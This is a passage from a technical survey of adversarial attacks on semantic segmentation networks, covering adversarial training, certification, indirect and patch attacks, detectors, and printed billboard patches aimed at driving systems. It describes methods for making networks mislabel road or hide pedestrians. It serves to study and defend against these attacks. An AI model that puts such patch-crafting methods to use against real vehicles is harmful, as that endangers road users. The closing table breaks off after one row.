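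Some of the apparent robustness may be gradient masking. Halmosi and colleagues scored each attack separately on DeepLabv3 for Cityscapes, using a per-image average of mIoU. DAG with its smaller step size cut the normal network from 51.2% to 5.5%, but the DDC-AT network only from 49.6% to 45.3%. An attack with the Adam optimiser and a cosine loss then cut the same DDC-AT network to 0.6%, so the training had made one attack fail without protecting the labels. Halmosi and colleagues did not try training on other mixtures, such as 75% attacked images, so their results don't show what share of attacked images is needed for robustness.

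Training only on attacked images protected networks but made them much less accurate on clean images. On Cityscapes, SegPGD-AT kept 20.3% mIoU under attack, but its score on clean images was less than half the normal network's.

On Pascal VOC, the gain nearly disappears when background pixels are excluded. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation images, so a map that labels everything as background would score 74% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 3.5%. The SegPGD-AT network's accuracy is 79.1% on clean images and 46.2% under attack, but on object pixels alone it is only 38.5% and 9.1%. The network has learned mainly to recognise background, and attacks can make it mislabel much of the background too.

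### What a robust starting point adds

PIR-AT is the clear exception to this pattern. On Pascal VOC, a UPerNet trained with it has about the same clean score as a normally trained one, and still reaches 64.7% mIoU under attack at ε = 4. Reducing its score to 9.7% takes ε = 12, while ε = 0.25 reduces a normally trained PSPNet to 12.9%. By this rough measure, the attacker needs a perturbation almost 50 times as large. Part of the difference may come from UPerNet's newer architecture, although a normally trained UPerNet also fell to zero at ε = 8.

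The comparison with SegPGD-AT doesn't show how much the robust backbone contributes, because the PIR-AT models also have a different architecture and training schedule. On ADE20K, at least, architecture mattered much less than training. The convolutional UPerNet and the transformer Segmenter, two very different designs with the same kind of training, kept similar shares of their clean mIoU at ε = 8 (22% and 27%).

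PIR-AT's scores have also fallen as attacks have improved, and each score is only an upper bound on the model's worst-case mIoU. For the UPerNet on Pascal VOC at ε = 8, a 300-step attack with plain cross-entropy reduces mIoU to 45.8%, TsallisPGD reduces it to 39.0%, and a combination of several fixed settings of the Tsallis loss reduces it to 36.3%. The ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues reduced it to 32.8% on what appears to be the same model, with the images scaled differently.

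On ADE20K, which has many rare classes, the UPerNet keeps more than half of its score at ε = 4, but its mIoU falls to 7.1% at ε = 8. Researchers disagree about whether perturbations of that size are visible. Arnab and colleagues began to see them at about ε = 4, while Halmosi and colleagues describe theirs as invisible at ε = 8.

*Robust SAM* uses a kind of adversarial training that takes much less compute. Long, Xu and colleagues factor the weights of SAM's last convolutional layers into three matrices, W = U P Vᵀ, where P is diagonal. They train only the 512 diagonal entries and freeze the rest of SAM's roughly 94 million parameters. Under their own attack, mIoU on Pascal VOC rose from 6.4% to 35.0%. The clean score with box prompts fell from 87.1% to 80.9%, and on SA-1B it fell from 94.0% to 74.0%.

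They trained and tested on collections of attacked images, and they don't describe recomputing the attacks on the finished model, as an attacker with the new weights would. Until someone runs this test, the 35.0% is comparable to the scores of JPEG compression against an attacker who doesn't know about the compression.

### Large objects survive and small ones vanish

The usual mIoU pools the pixels of the whole test set before dividing, so one large object can outweigh many small ones. Halmosi and colleagues added a second average, which gives every image the same weight:

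NmIoU = (1/NC) · Σₙ Σ_c TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn)

Here N is the number of images, C is the number of classes, and TP_cn is the number of true positives for class c in image n. If an image doesn't contain a class and the network doesn't predict it there, that class would give 0/0, so it has to be left out for that image.

Suppose one photograph shows a bird that fills 50,000 pixels and another shows a bird that fills 500. Under attack, the network still segments the large bird perfectly but misses the small one entirely. The pooled IoU for birds is 50,000/50,500, or 99%. The per-image average is 50%, because the IoU is 100% in the first photograph and 0% in the second.

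The PIR-AT models look much less robust when mIoU is averaged per image than when it is pooled. Under attack, the smaller UPerNet drops from 72.1% to 32.8% in pooled mIoU and from 74.1% to 13.2% in per-image mIoU. Leaving out the background lowers the attacked per-image score to 7.3%. The larger UPerNet does no better, with attacked scores of 32.7% pooled and 12.9% per image. In examples from Halmosi and colleagues, the attack removes small birds entirely from the predicted segmentation but leaves much of a large bird. They suggest that the network learns to protect large objects at the expense of small ones.

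The way they combined the ten attacks could exaggerate the gap a little. For each image they kept the attack that gave it the lowest mIoU, which minimises the per-image average exactly but the pooled score only approximately. The effect can't be large, because SEA, which targets the pooled score, left a similar score of 34.6%.

PIR-AT's advantage under attack almost disappears when scores are averaged per image. The SegPGD-AT network trained only on attacked images scores 13.3% and the PIR-AT model 13.2%, although the SegPGD-AT network's pooled score is 5.9%. PIR-AT still scores higher on objects alone (7.3% against 3.6%) and far higher on clean images.

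The evidence for this size bias comes from two PIR-AT models on one dataset. The other robust models, including those for Cityscapes, scored higher when results were averaged per image than when they were pooled across images. Such a bias would do the most harm in driving, because distant pedestrians cover few pixels, but the PIR-AT models tested were not trained on street scenes.

### What a certificate guarantees

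Every score under attack is an upper limit on a model's robustness, since a better attack may lower it. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change a pixel's label. The proof holds whatever method the attacker uses, so gradient masking can't inflate this limit.

Randomised smoothing obtains such a proof by adding noise. It makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and takes a majority vote at every pixel. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under this noise, with p above one half, the vote can't change for any perturbation shorter than

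R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 0.9 the radius R is 1.28σ, and for p = 0.99 it is 2.33σ.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound from the votes. If all 100 copies agree on a pixel and the guarantee may fail with a probability of at most 0.1%, the bound for that pixel alone is 0.933. Covering all 524,288 pixels of a 1024 × 512 image at once means dividing the 0.1% among them, which lowers the bound to 0.818 and the radius to 0.91σ. With σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 64 colour levels of noise, the radius is 0.23.

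A radius of 0.23 is very small if the attacker can change the whole image. Changing each of the 1.57 million colour values by ε gives a total change of length about 1,254ε, so the radius covers roughly a twentieth of a level per value. Using ten thousand copies raises the radius to 0.72, or 0.15 levels per value, but takes a hundred times as much computation. Covering ε = 8 would take a radius of 39. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who can alter only a few values, because a radius of 0.72 allows a change of 18 levels to each of 100 colour values.

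An ordinary PSPNet for Cityscapes loses most of its mIoU under much milder noise than this method uses, so the network must first be trained on noisy images. The method must also leave pixels unlabeled where the votes are split, which is most likely along the borders between objects.

A Lipschitz certificate avoids both the noise and the repeated runs. It uses an upper limit, L, on how much the gap between two class scores can change per unit of perturbation length. If the highest score at a pixel exceeds every other by a margin of at least m, no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the label. One forward pass gives the margin for every pixel.

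Keeping L small is hard. A simple upper limit on L for a whole network is the product of the limits for its layers, so 50 layers that can each double a change give a factor of about 10¹⁵, which makes the certificate worthless. Designers therefore restrict each layer during training so that it can't enlarge a change, but these networks usually label clean images less accurately.

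## How a perturbation in one region changes labels elsewhere

In 2017, Fischer and colleagues hid pedestrians from a street-scene network using noise that always covered the pedestrians, either alone or along with the rest of the image. Nakka and Salzmann (2019) showed in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* that noise at least 100 pixels away from people and vehicles can also make them disappear from the label map. They call this an indirect local attack. It works on networks that use distant parts of the image as context, but hardly at all on a plain FCN.

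### Routes across the image

In a plain convolutional network, information spreads by a few positions per layer, and distant pixels usually have almost no influence on the output at a given position. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this influence by computing the gradient of the output at the central pixel with respect to every input pixel, averaged over 1,000 images. In a network with ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone, the gradient was large only in a fairly small area around the centre, but in Segmenter, a transformer, it was large across almost the whole image.

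Global average pooling carries information across the image in one step. It computes the mean of the features h at all N positions:

z = (1/N) · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)

If a patch covers 2.3% of the positions and changes the features there by Δ on average, z changes by 0.023 · Δ. The network then attaches z to the local features at every position, so the same shift appears even at positions far from the patch.

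A shift of 0.023 · Δ can still change labels, because features have no fixed maximum as colour values do, and small shifts across many features add up, as they do in a gradient-sign attack. Suppose the patch changes each of 512 features by 10, which moves each pooled value by 0.23. If every shift favours the same wrong class and the weights that follow have an average size of 0.02, that class's score rises by 512 × 0.23 × 0.02 = 2.4 relative to the correct class's score at every pixel. This is enough to overturn a correct label that was ten times as probable as the wrong one.

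Pooling gives every position the same weight. Attention computes the weights from the image, so an attacker can change them. Position i gives position j the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢ_N))

where sᵢⱼ is a score for how well the features at the two positions match. With 1,000 positions and equal scores, a patch that covers 23 of them receives 2.3% of the weight. If the attacker raises the patch's scores by 3, its share grows to 32%, and if the attacker raises them by 5, it grows to 78%.

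### Two masks and a two-part loss

Nakka and Salzmann, at the Swiss university EPFL, describe an attack by two masks, which are maps of zeros and ones the size of the image. The perturbation mask M marks the pixels that the attacker may change, and the fooling mask F marks the pixels whose labels should change. In an indirect attack the two masks don't overlap. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

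Σ (cross-entropy for the target label, over pixels in F) + Σ (cross-entropy for the original label, over all other pixels)

when the network receives x + M · δ. The first sum pulls the chosen pixels towards their new labels, and the second keeps the rest of the map as it was. The original labels are the network's own predictions on the clean image.

For street scenes, Nakka and Salzmann perturbed only pixels of static classes such as road, building and sky (M) to change the labels of people, riders and vehicles (F). The target for each pixel in F was the nearest static label. They ran PGD for up to 100 steps and stopped once 90% of the pixels in F had their target label, so 90% is effectively the highest possible score. They used 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the picture, because even a network that uses little context could confuse very small objects with their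 nearby surroundings.

Weak noise was enough when it could cover all the static areas. At a budget of about 2.5 colour levels, PSPNet gave 85% of the pixels in F their target label, compared with 29% for FCN. Generally, more than 98% of the other pixels kept their labels.

### Moving the noise further away

To test how far the influence reaches, Nakka and Salzmann then kept the noise a minimum distance from every person and vehicle. The images were 1024 pixels wide. PSANet and DANet, two networks that hadn't appeared in the earlier comparisons, both let each position draw on features from all the others. DRN relies on dilated convolutions, and U-Net shrinks the image and then enlarges it again with the help of skip connections. The table shows the share of person and vehicle pixels that took their target label:

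| Network | Clean mIoU | Anywhere static | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 64% | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67% | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72% | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | 34% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

These shares understate the disruption because they leave out pixels that changed to a class the attacker didn't choose. At 100 pixels, 97% of the person and vehicle pixels in PSANet changed class, but only 65% changed to the target class.

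The noise in this test was clearly visible. Its limit was half the full colour range, and according to the supplement to Nakka and Salzmann's preprint, the largest change at a distance of 100 pixels averaged from 64 levels for PSANet to 120 for U-Net. Changes for FCN reached up to about 97 levels, more than for PSPNet or PSANet, so weaker noise doesn't explain FCN's resistance.

When the test limited the perturbation's total length instead of its largest change, the results at the same distance were 66% for PSANet and 2% for FCN. The figure for PSPNet is uncertain because the main paper reports 23% and the preprint's supplement reports 56%.

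### Finding the most sensitive places

An attacker who can alter only a small part of a scene needs to know which part matters most. Nakka and Salzmann find it by dividing the static area into rectangular blocks and adding two penalties to the loss:

λ₂ · Σ ‖δₜ‖ + λ₁ · ‖δ‖²

Here δₜ is the part of the perturbation in block t, and ‖δₜ‖ is its length. The first penalty, called group sparsity, tends to remove the perturbation from whole blocks. Its slope stays the same however small a block's perturbation becomes, so the perturbation shrinks to zero in any block where it contributes too little to the attack. A squared penalty would leave a little noise in every block, because its slope approaches zero as the perturbation shrinks.

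The attack then runs in two stages:

1. Optimise with a large λ₂ and rank the blocks by the length of their perturbation.
2. Keep only the highest-ranked blocks, set λ₂ to zero and optimise again.

On Cityscapes, each block measured 120 × 60 pixels. Keeping 5% of the static area left about three blocks per image, and noise in those blocks made PSANet assign the target label to 44% of the person and vehicle pixels. The figure was 21% for both PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% for DRN and 1% for FCN. The largest changes averaged about 25 to 40 levels.

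On Pascal VOC, where the attack changed the background to hide the objects, the two networks tested were again far apart:

| Share of the background that the attacker may change | FCN | PSANet |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 68% |
| 15% | 27% | 77% |
| 10% | 22% | 80% |
| 5% | 12% | 69% |

(The preprint's main table repeats the Cityscapes figures here by mistake. These are the corrected ones that Nakka and Salzmann published at the ECCV conference in 2020.)

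PSANet's column can't show the strongest possible attacks. The blocks covering 25% of the background include all those covering 10%, so an attacker with the larger area could use the same perturbation and reach at least 80%. The search evidently found a weaker attack, partly because its penalty on the size of the noise favours weaker perturbations when they can be spread over a larger area.

### One patch for every image

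The attacks so far compute new noise for each image. Nakka and Salzmann also trained a universal patch, which stays the same for every image, as the whole-image universal noise of 2017 does. They placed it at the centre of the picture, trained it on 100 Cityscapes images and tested it on 400 others. The aim was to change as many labels as possible anywhere in the image, so the loss had no term for preserving the rest of the map. These are the shares of all labels that changed:

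| Network | Patch covers 1% | 2.3% | 4% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| U-Net | 26% | 58% | 76% | 90% |

The patch can change colour values by up to 77 levels, so it is strong, visible noise. With a patch covering 2.3% of the image, the damaged labels in FCN, including those underneath the patch, covered at most 4% of the image, and most were probably on or near the patch. In PSANet, they covered an area 26 times the size of the patch.

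PSPNet's scores are consistent with averaging. The pooled values shift in proportion to the patch's area, and labels start to flip in large numbers once the shift exceeds the correct class's lead. When the patch grows from 4% to 9% of the image, its area slightly more than doubles and the share of changed labels triples. DANet's scores fit the pattern expected of attention less well, because it resisted small patches about as well as PSPNet did. An attacker can use an attention layer to increase a patch's weight, but the effect on labels elsewhere depends on how the rest of the network processes the layer's output.

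On Pascal VOC, a universal patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 8% of the labels in PSANet and 7% in FCN, so PSANet's extreme weakness to small patches did not carry over to this dataset. The gap between the models reappeared when the patch covered 9% of the image, changing 56% of the labels in PSANet and 20% in FCN. Noise computed for each image had worked well on the same PSANet, so distant regions clearly influence its labels on this dataset too. A small fixed pattern may be harder to train for photographs of varied scenes than for streets with roughly the same layout.

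The effect also occurs in newer networks built for speed. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a patch trained on Cityscapes made one of them, PIDNet-L, mislabel pixels outside the patch.

### Accuracy or context

Nakka and Salzmann's results only partly support their conclusion that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks. DANet and FCN have almost the same clean mIoU on Cityscapes, at 67% and 66%, but noise 100 pixels away changed 43% of person and vehicle pixels to their target label in DANet and none in FCN. U-Net was about as vulnerable as PSANet, even though it is by far the least accurate of the six networks.

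Neither comparison is perfectly controlled. The preprint's supplement shows that DANet used a 101-layer ResNet and FCN used a 50-layer one, although the main text describes the backbone as shared. Nakka and Salzmann had to train U-Net themselves, and a poorly trained network may be easy to fool for reasons unrelated to context.

FCN, PSPNet and PSANet make a better comparison because they have the same 50-layer backbone and come from the same public collection of models. The main difference is the module that supplies context. It raises clean mIoU by 6 or 7 points and the attack's success at 100 pixels from 0% to 60% or more. Context therefore explains the results better than accuracy does. The two often go together because designers add context to improve accuracy.

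The attacker's goal also affects how much a source of context helps. *IPatch* (Mirsky, 2023) tested patches on 37 models trained on CamVid street scenes. Each patch was meant to make the model predict a chosen class at a chosen location far from the patch, such as pavement in the middle of a road. The patches succeeded up to 93% of the time on average on the most vulnerable models. PSPNet was the least vulnerable architecture, while Unet++ and a feature pyramid network, which both combine features from several scales, were the most vulnerable.

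This ranking is consistent with the earlier one because Mirsky did not include a plain FCN. PSPNet's resistance may also come from its pooling. A global average affects every position equally, so an attacker can use it to help corrupt a whole map but not to target one spot. Mirsky attributes the other networks' vulnerability to skip connections and similar pathways, which let a patch's features bypass part of the network.

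Mirsky's patches also depended on the surrounding scene. They couldn't create distant objects on a blank image, and extending an existing region was easier than creating an isolated one. Changing a distant label may therefore require the patch to imitate something that normally occurs near the target class. For example, imitating water could make the model more likely to predict a boat.

Mirsky did not clip the patches' colours to the valid range, so a camera could never record some of them. This seriously limits what can be concluded from the success rates, although they do show how far a patch's influence can reach. The patches also stood out clearly in the predicted label maps, and attempts to hide them there weakened the attack.

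### Attention in transformers

Yuan and colleagues tested attention more broadly on ADE20K. They placed a 150 × 150 pixel patch in the lower right corner of each image. They computed the patch separately for each image and let it use any valid colour. On a 512 × 512 image, the patch covers 8.6% of the area. The target map kept the outline of every region but replaced each class with one that didn't occur in the image.

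The last column gives the mIoU between the network's output and this target map, so a high figure means a successful attack:

| Network (backbone) | Attention | Clean mIoU | Match with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet (ConvNeXt) | None | – | 5.9% |
| FCN (ResNet-101) | None | – | 7.0% |
| FPN (PoolFormer) | None | – | 9.6% |
| UPerNet (Swin) | Local | 47.6% | 22.8% |
| SeMask (Swin) | Local | 49.4% | 30.6% |
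| Non-local network (ResNet-50) | Global | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| SegFormer (MiT) | Global | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| Segmenter (ViT) | Global | 49.7% | 70.4% |
| UPerNet (DeiT) | Global | 45.4% | 79.2% |

Swin computes attention only within small windows, which it shifts from layer to layer, so information takes several layers to cross the image. The three UPerNets differ only in their backbones. The match with the target rises from 5.9% without attention to 22.8% with local attention and 79.2% with global attention.

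Two other networks help separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the transformer design. PoolFormer has the overall structure of a transformer but uses simple pooling instead of attention, and the attack largely failed on it. The non-local network is a ResNet with global attention added on top, and the attack was far more effective on it than on FCN.

Accuracy again does not predict vulnerability. Of the five transformers in the table with known clean scores, UPerNet with DeiT has the lowest, and it was the easiest to attack. SeMask has one of the highest clean scores, and its match with the target was less than half that of UPerNet with DeiT.

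The patch's position made little difference. Against SegFormer, the match was 46.6% to 49.3% for patches in the four corners and 52.4% for one at the centre. If the patch's influence faded with distance, a corner patch would have been much less effective. Size mattered more. The match was 31.7% for a patch 100 pixels wide and 55.6% for one 175 pixels wide.

These results are the opposite of some findings for noise that covers the whole image. In transfer tests with such noise, transformers kept more of their scores than convolutional networks did. Yuan and colleagues cite a study in which image classifiers with global attention resisted whole-image noise better than those with local attention. They suggest that a classifier can ignore a damaged region and use the rest of the image, whereas a segmentation network has to label every pixel, and global attention can spread the damage to all of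 them.

### Limiting the weight of a patch

A designer can cap attention weights to keep a patch from receiving too much attention. Yuan and colleagues compress the attention scores before the softmax so that no position can receive more than 30% of another position's attention. They also randomly drop half of the attention weights during both training and inference. Together, these changes reduced the match with the target from 49.3% to 33.7% for SegFormer and from 79.2% to 51.7% for the UPerNet with DeiT, while clean mIoU fell by less than a point. The cap accounted for nearly all of SegFormer's gain, reducing the match to 34.1% on its own.

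The protection is only partial because the cap limits the attention to each position, and a patch covers many positions. Suppose a transformer divides a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. A patch 150 pixels wide covers about 88 of them. Under the formula for the cap, one square with the highest possible score gets 30% of the attention if all the others have the lowest. If all 88 squares have the highest score and the rest have the lowest, the 88 together get about 98%.

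Yuan and colleagues also tried two attacks designed for their defence, which add terms to increase the patch's attention or make the attention weights more uneven. Both did worse against the protected SegFormer than the ordinary attack. Their matches were about 31%, compared with 33.7% for the ordinary attack and 39.1% for an adapted version of the classifier attack AutoAttack. As with CRF-RNN, the weakness of the better-informed attacks suggests that the tests have not measured the network's full vulnerability.

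### Detecting an attack from its features

A defender could also leave the network as it is and try to notice when someone has attacked it. The obvious place to look is the label map, but an indirect attack leaves most of the map correct and replaces the rest with plausible labels. Nakka and Salzmann look at the network's internal features instead. They first record the average features μ_c of each class c in every layer, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features normally vary. The score of a position with features h is then

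max over c of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which measures distance relative to the normal spread. If a single feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6 is two standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 4. If the standard deviation were 2, the squared distance would be 0.25.

A logistic regression combines the scores from several layers and estimates whether an attack has changed the label at that position. A second regression uses the scores summed over all positions to estimate whether the image as a whole has been attacked.

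Nakka and Salzmann compared this detector with two older ones. Spatial consistency, by Xiao and colleagues, runs the network on 50 pairs of overlapping crops and checks whether the labels agree where the crops overlap. Resynthesis generates a new image from the predicted label map and compares it with the original.

The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen attacked image more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These are the results for PSANet on Cityscapes:

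| Attack | Labels changed | Spatial consistency | Resynthesis | Feature distance | Feature distance, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the whole image | 92% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Universal patch | 60% | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Noise on all static areas | 12% | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Noise in the most sensitive blocks | 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Spatial consistency detects attacks that disrupt the entire map, but it does no better than guessing when the noise is confined to a few blocks, because most crops look much as they would in a clean image. Feature distance detected the same attack with scores of 0.87 for FCN, 0.90 for PSPNet and 0.98 for DANet. It can also locate the mislabelled pixels, even though the attacker did not change their colours.

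The perfect scores come from a small test set. Nakka and Salzmann trained the detector on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, which leaves about 30 of the 150 street scenes for testing against the attacks on people and vehicles. The attacks also weren't designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector could add its score to the loss, since every part of the calculation has a usable gradient, and look for a perturbation that changes the labels while keeping the features close to normal.

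### A guarantee against small patches

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a detector that a patch attacker can't evade. The detector masks part of the image, fills the gap with an inpainting program and segments the result. It repeats this with masks in different places, chosen so that at least one completely hides a patch of a given size, wherever it is. The attacker can't influence the labels in that copy. If all the copies would have given a pixel the same label without the attack, and the patch changes that label in any of them, the labels no longer match and the detector flags the pixel.

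For patches covering 1% of the image, the best version with column-shaped masks labelled about 64% of pixels correctly with a guarantee. It labelled another 20% or so correctly but flagged them because their labels differed between the masked copies even without an attack.

Recovering the correct labels is harder than detecting an attack. Detection keeps the original label map, so the network's clean mIoU in these tests stayed at 53.1%. Recovery replaces that map with one based on the masked copies. Even for patches half as large, this lowered clean mIoU to 24.9% at best and guaranteed the correct label for only 46% of pixels.

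## Driving: from digital noise to printed patches

Digital attacks work as well on driving footage as on other images. Pavlitska and colleagues trained a DeepLabv3+ on A2D2, a collection of city and motorway scenes. Ten steps of PGD at a budget of about 13 levels cut its mIoU from 39.4% to 1.0%, and a single universal pattern cut it to 3.6%. Both attacks require altering every frame after it leaves the camera and before it reaches the network. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues point out in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) that an attacker with that much access to a car has more effective options. An attacker without it has to put an object where the camera will see it.

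### What a physical attacker gives up

A digital attacker can set every colour value of a known image. A poster beside the road covers a small part of the picture, and its size there depends on the distance. For a camera with a 90-degree field of view and images of 2048 × 1024 pixels, a flat surface of A square metres facing the camera from Z metres away covers about

A / (2Z²)

of the image. A poster of 1 × 2 metres therefore fills 4% of the image at 5 metres, 1% at 10 metres and 0.25% at 20 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 10 metres in 0.7 seconds.

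The camera also sees the poster from changing angles and in changing light. The attacker doesn't know which cars and people will be in the scene, so the pattern has to be universal. An attacker who doesn't know the network must also rely on transfer.

Printing also reduces the attacker's control over the pattern, because printers can't produce every colour, and both the printer and the camera blur fine detail. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary material for the paper “Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation”*, describe two penalties that help prepare a pattern for these limits. One grows with the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns. The other is the product of the distances between a pixel's colour and each printable colour, so it is zero if the printer can produce that colour exactly. They found the smoothness penalty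 crucial and switched the other one off. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) is stricter about colour and limits its decals, which target cameras looking down from the air, to the range of colours measured from real inks.

### Patches pasted into Cityscapes

The most thorough physical tests come from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (WACV 2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested patches on Cityscapes photographs, then in the driving simulator CARLA, and finally on a real street. They attacked three networks built for real-time use (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet) and, on Cityscapes only, the slower PSPNet.

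They trained each patch on 250 images and tested it on the 500 validation images. To prepare it for changing views, they averaged over random positions, sizes and noise (expectation over transformation, or EOT). Their loss ignores the pixels under the patch and splits the others into two groups, which gives the gradient

γ · (gradient from correct pixels, scaled to length 1) + (1 − γ) · (gradient from wrong pixels, scaled to length 1)

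where γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. The attack thus concentrates on correct pixels at first and shifts its weight as they flip, much as SegPGD does.

The table shows mIoU for the largest patch, 300 × 600 pixels or 8.6% of the image:

| Network | No patch | Random colours | Patch with EOT | Patch without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 60% | 38% | 28% |
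| BiSeNet | 69% | 54% | 19% | 5% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 65% | 45% | 9% |
| PSPNet | 79% | 67% | 1% | 0% |

The random patch is the right baseline because any poster hides part of the scene. Compared with that baseline, EOT patches lowered the real-time networks' scores by 20 to 35 points and eliminated nearly all of PSPNet's. PSPNet's larger drop fits its use of distant context, described in the previous section. With the smallest patch, 150 × 300 pixels, the three real-time networks lost only 8 to 18 points.

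In the follow-up, Rossolini and colleagues divided the same area between two patches, one in each half of the picture, and excluded the pixels under the patches from the score. ICNet's score fell to 43% with the single large patch and to 21% with the pair. DDRNet fell to 53% and 35% respectively, while BiSeNet scored about the same with either (22% and 20%). Two billboards may therefore be more useful to an attacker than one large one.

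They also tried to make one class disappear, which matters more for a car than the average score. These are the IoUs of the attacked class before and after the attack, with two patches. The per-image attacks compute new patches for each picture:

| Network | Road to pavement, per image | Road to pavement, universal | Pedestrians to surroundings, per image | Pedestrians to surroundings, universal |
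|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 96% → 81% | 98% → 94% | 48% → 19% | 76% → 73% |
| BiSeNet | 96% → 7% | 98% → 37% | 56% → 30% | 85% → 70% |
| DDRNet | 97% → 0% | 98% → 12% | 65% → 26% | 89% → 88% |

Universal patches could make two of the three networks label road as pavement, but they hardly affected the labelling of pedestrians. Road lies in roughly the same place in every picture, while pedestrians can appear anywhere and at any size. The universal noise of 2017 did hide most pedestrians, but it covered the whole image. A physical attacker has to use universal patches, so the last column is more relevant to hiding pedestrians, and it shows little success even before the patches are printed.

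### Billboards in a simulator

CARLA renders a three-dimensional town, so a patch on a virtual billboard changes size and perspective as the car moves. Nesti and colleagues retrained the three real-time networks on CARLA images and put a billboard in each of three places. The patch measured 3.75 × 7.5 metres. They developed a "scene-specific" attack, which uses the exact positions of the camera and billboard to calculate how the patch will look in each training image. EOT approximates this with random shifts and sizes.

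The next table gives mIoU with random colours and then with the scene-specific patch. The results for two billboards come from the follow-up, where each billboard carried a full-size patch:

| Network | Billboards | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | One | 51% → 48% | 64% → 61% | 63% → 59% |
| ICNet | Two | 43% → 39% | 58% → 55% | 64% → 54% |
| BiSeNet | One | 44% → 31% | 60% → 58% | 47% → 45% |
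| BiSeNet | Two | 39% → 23% | 55% → 53% | 44% → 42% |
| DDRNet | One | 51% → 46% | 62% → 49% | 65% → 59% |
| DDRNet | Two | 48% → 39% | 58% → 47% | 66% → 58% |

One billboard lowered the networks' scores by 5.7 points on average, and two lowered them by 7.2. A patch with the same number of pixels, pasted into Cityscapes images, had lowered the same three networks' scores by 12.7 points. Patches computed without EOT were the strongest on Cityscapes, but in the simulator they never lowered a network's score by more than 2 points.

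The scores probably understate the damage somewhat. Nesti and colleagues kept all the Cityscapes classes, including some that never occur in CARLA and usually score zero. An attack can't lower a score of zero, so the average falls less than it would if every class were present. The average also mixes distant views with close ones. In some close views, ICNet failed to recognize parts of the pavement, which they describe in their supplement as a possible safety threat.

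### A poster on a real street

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues mounted an action camera on a dashboard and collected 1,000 images in their city. The images had no hand-made labels, so they used ICNet's predictions on the clean images instead. They trained a patch with EOT, printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster and filmed it as they approached.

The poster changed a sizeable area of the label map, while a poster with random colours did not. But the errors stayed near the poster and shrank with distance. Without true labels, the researchers couldn't calculate an mIoU, so they couldn't measure with a single figure how much weaker the attack was on the street than in the simulator.

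Rossolini and colleagues painted the poster white in each recorded frame, ran the network again and counted the pixels outside the poster whose labels changed. In the earlier, more distant frames, fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster changed labels. The effect grew as the camera approached.

They also tested a detector on the same film. It adds up unusually strong activations in one layer of the network and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. It caught two of the closest frames but missed an earlier one in which the poster had affected several areas. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of clean calibration images. At 30 frames per second, that rate would mean about 18 false alarms a minute, so a car would need a further check before braking. Patches optimised to avoid the detector escaped it on Cityscapes but had little effect on the labels.

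The patches in these tests were made for a known network. When Nesti and colleagues tested Cityscapes patches on other networks, most of the effect usually disappeared. A medium-sized patch made for PSPNet lowered PSPNet's score to 23% but left ICNet's at 65%, compared with 67% for a patch of random colours. DDRNet was an exception, as patches made for ICNet and BiSeNet each lowered its score to 62%, close to the 59% from its own patch and well below the 71% for random colours.

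### Newer patches

Research since then has improved transfer more than it has improved physical testing. Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, trained one patch against a convolutional network, PIDNet-S, and a transformer, SegFormer. They first attack the transformer alone, then both networks together, with a term that rewards changes on which the two gradients agree. The patch covers 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. These are its results on four networks that played no part in the training:

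| Network | No patch | Random colours | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.8% | 86.2% | 73.9% |
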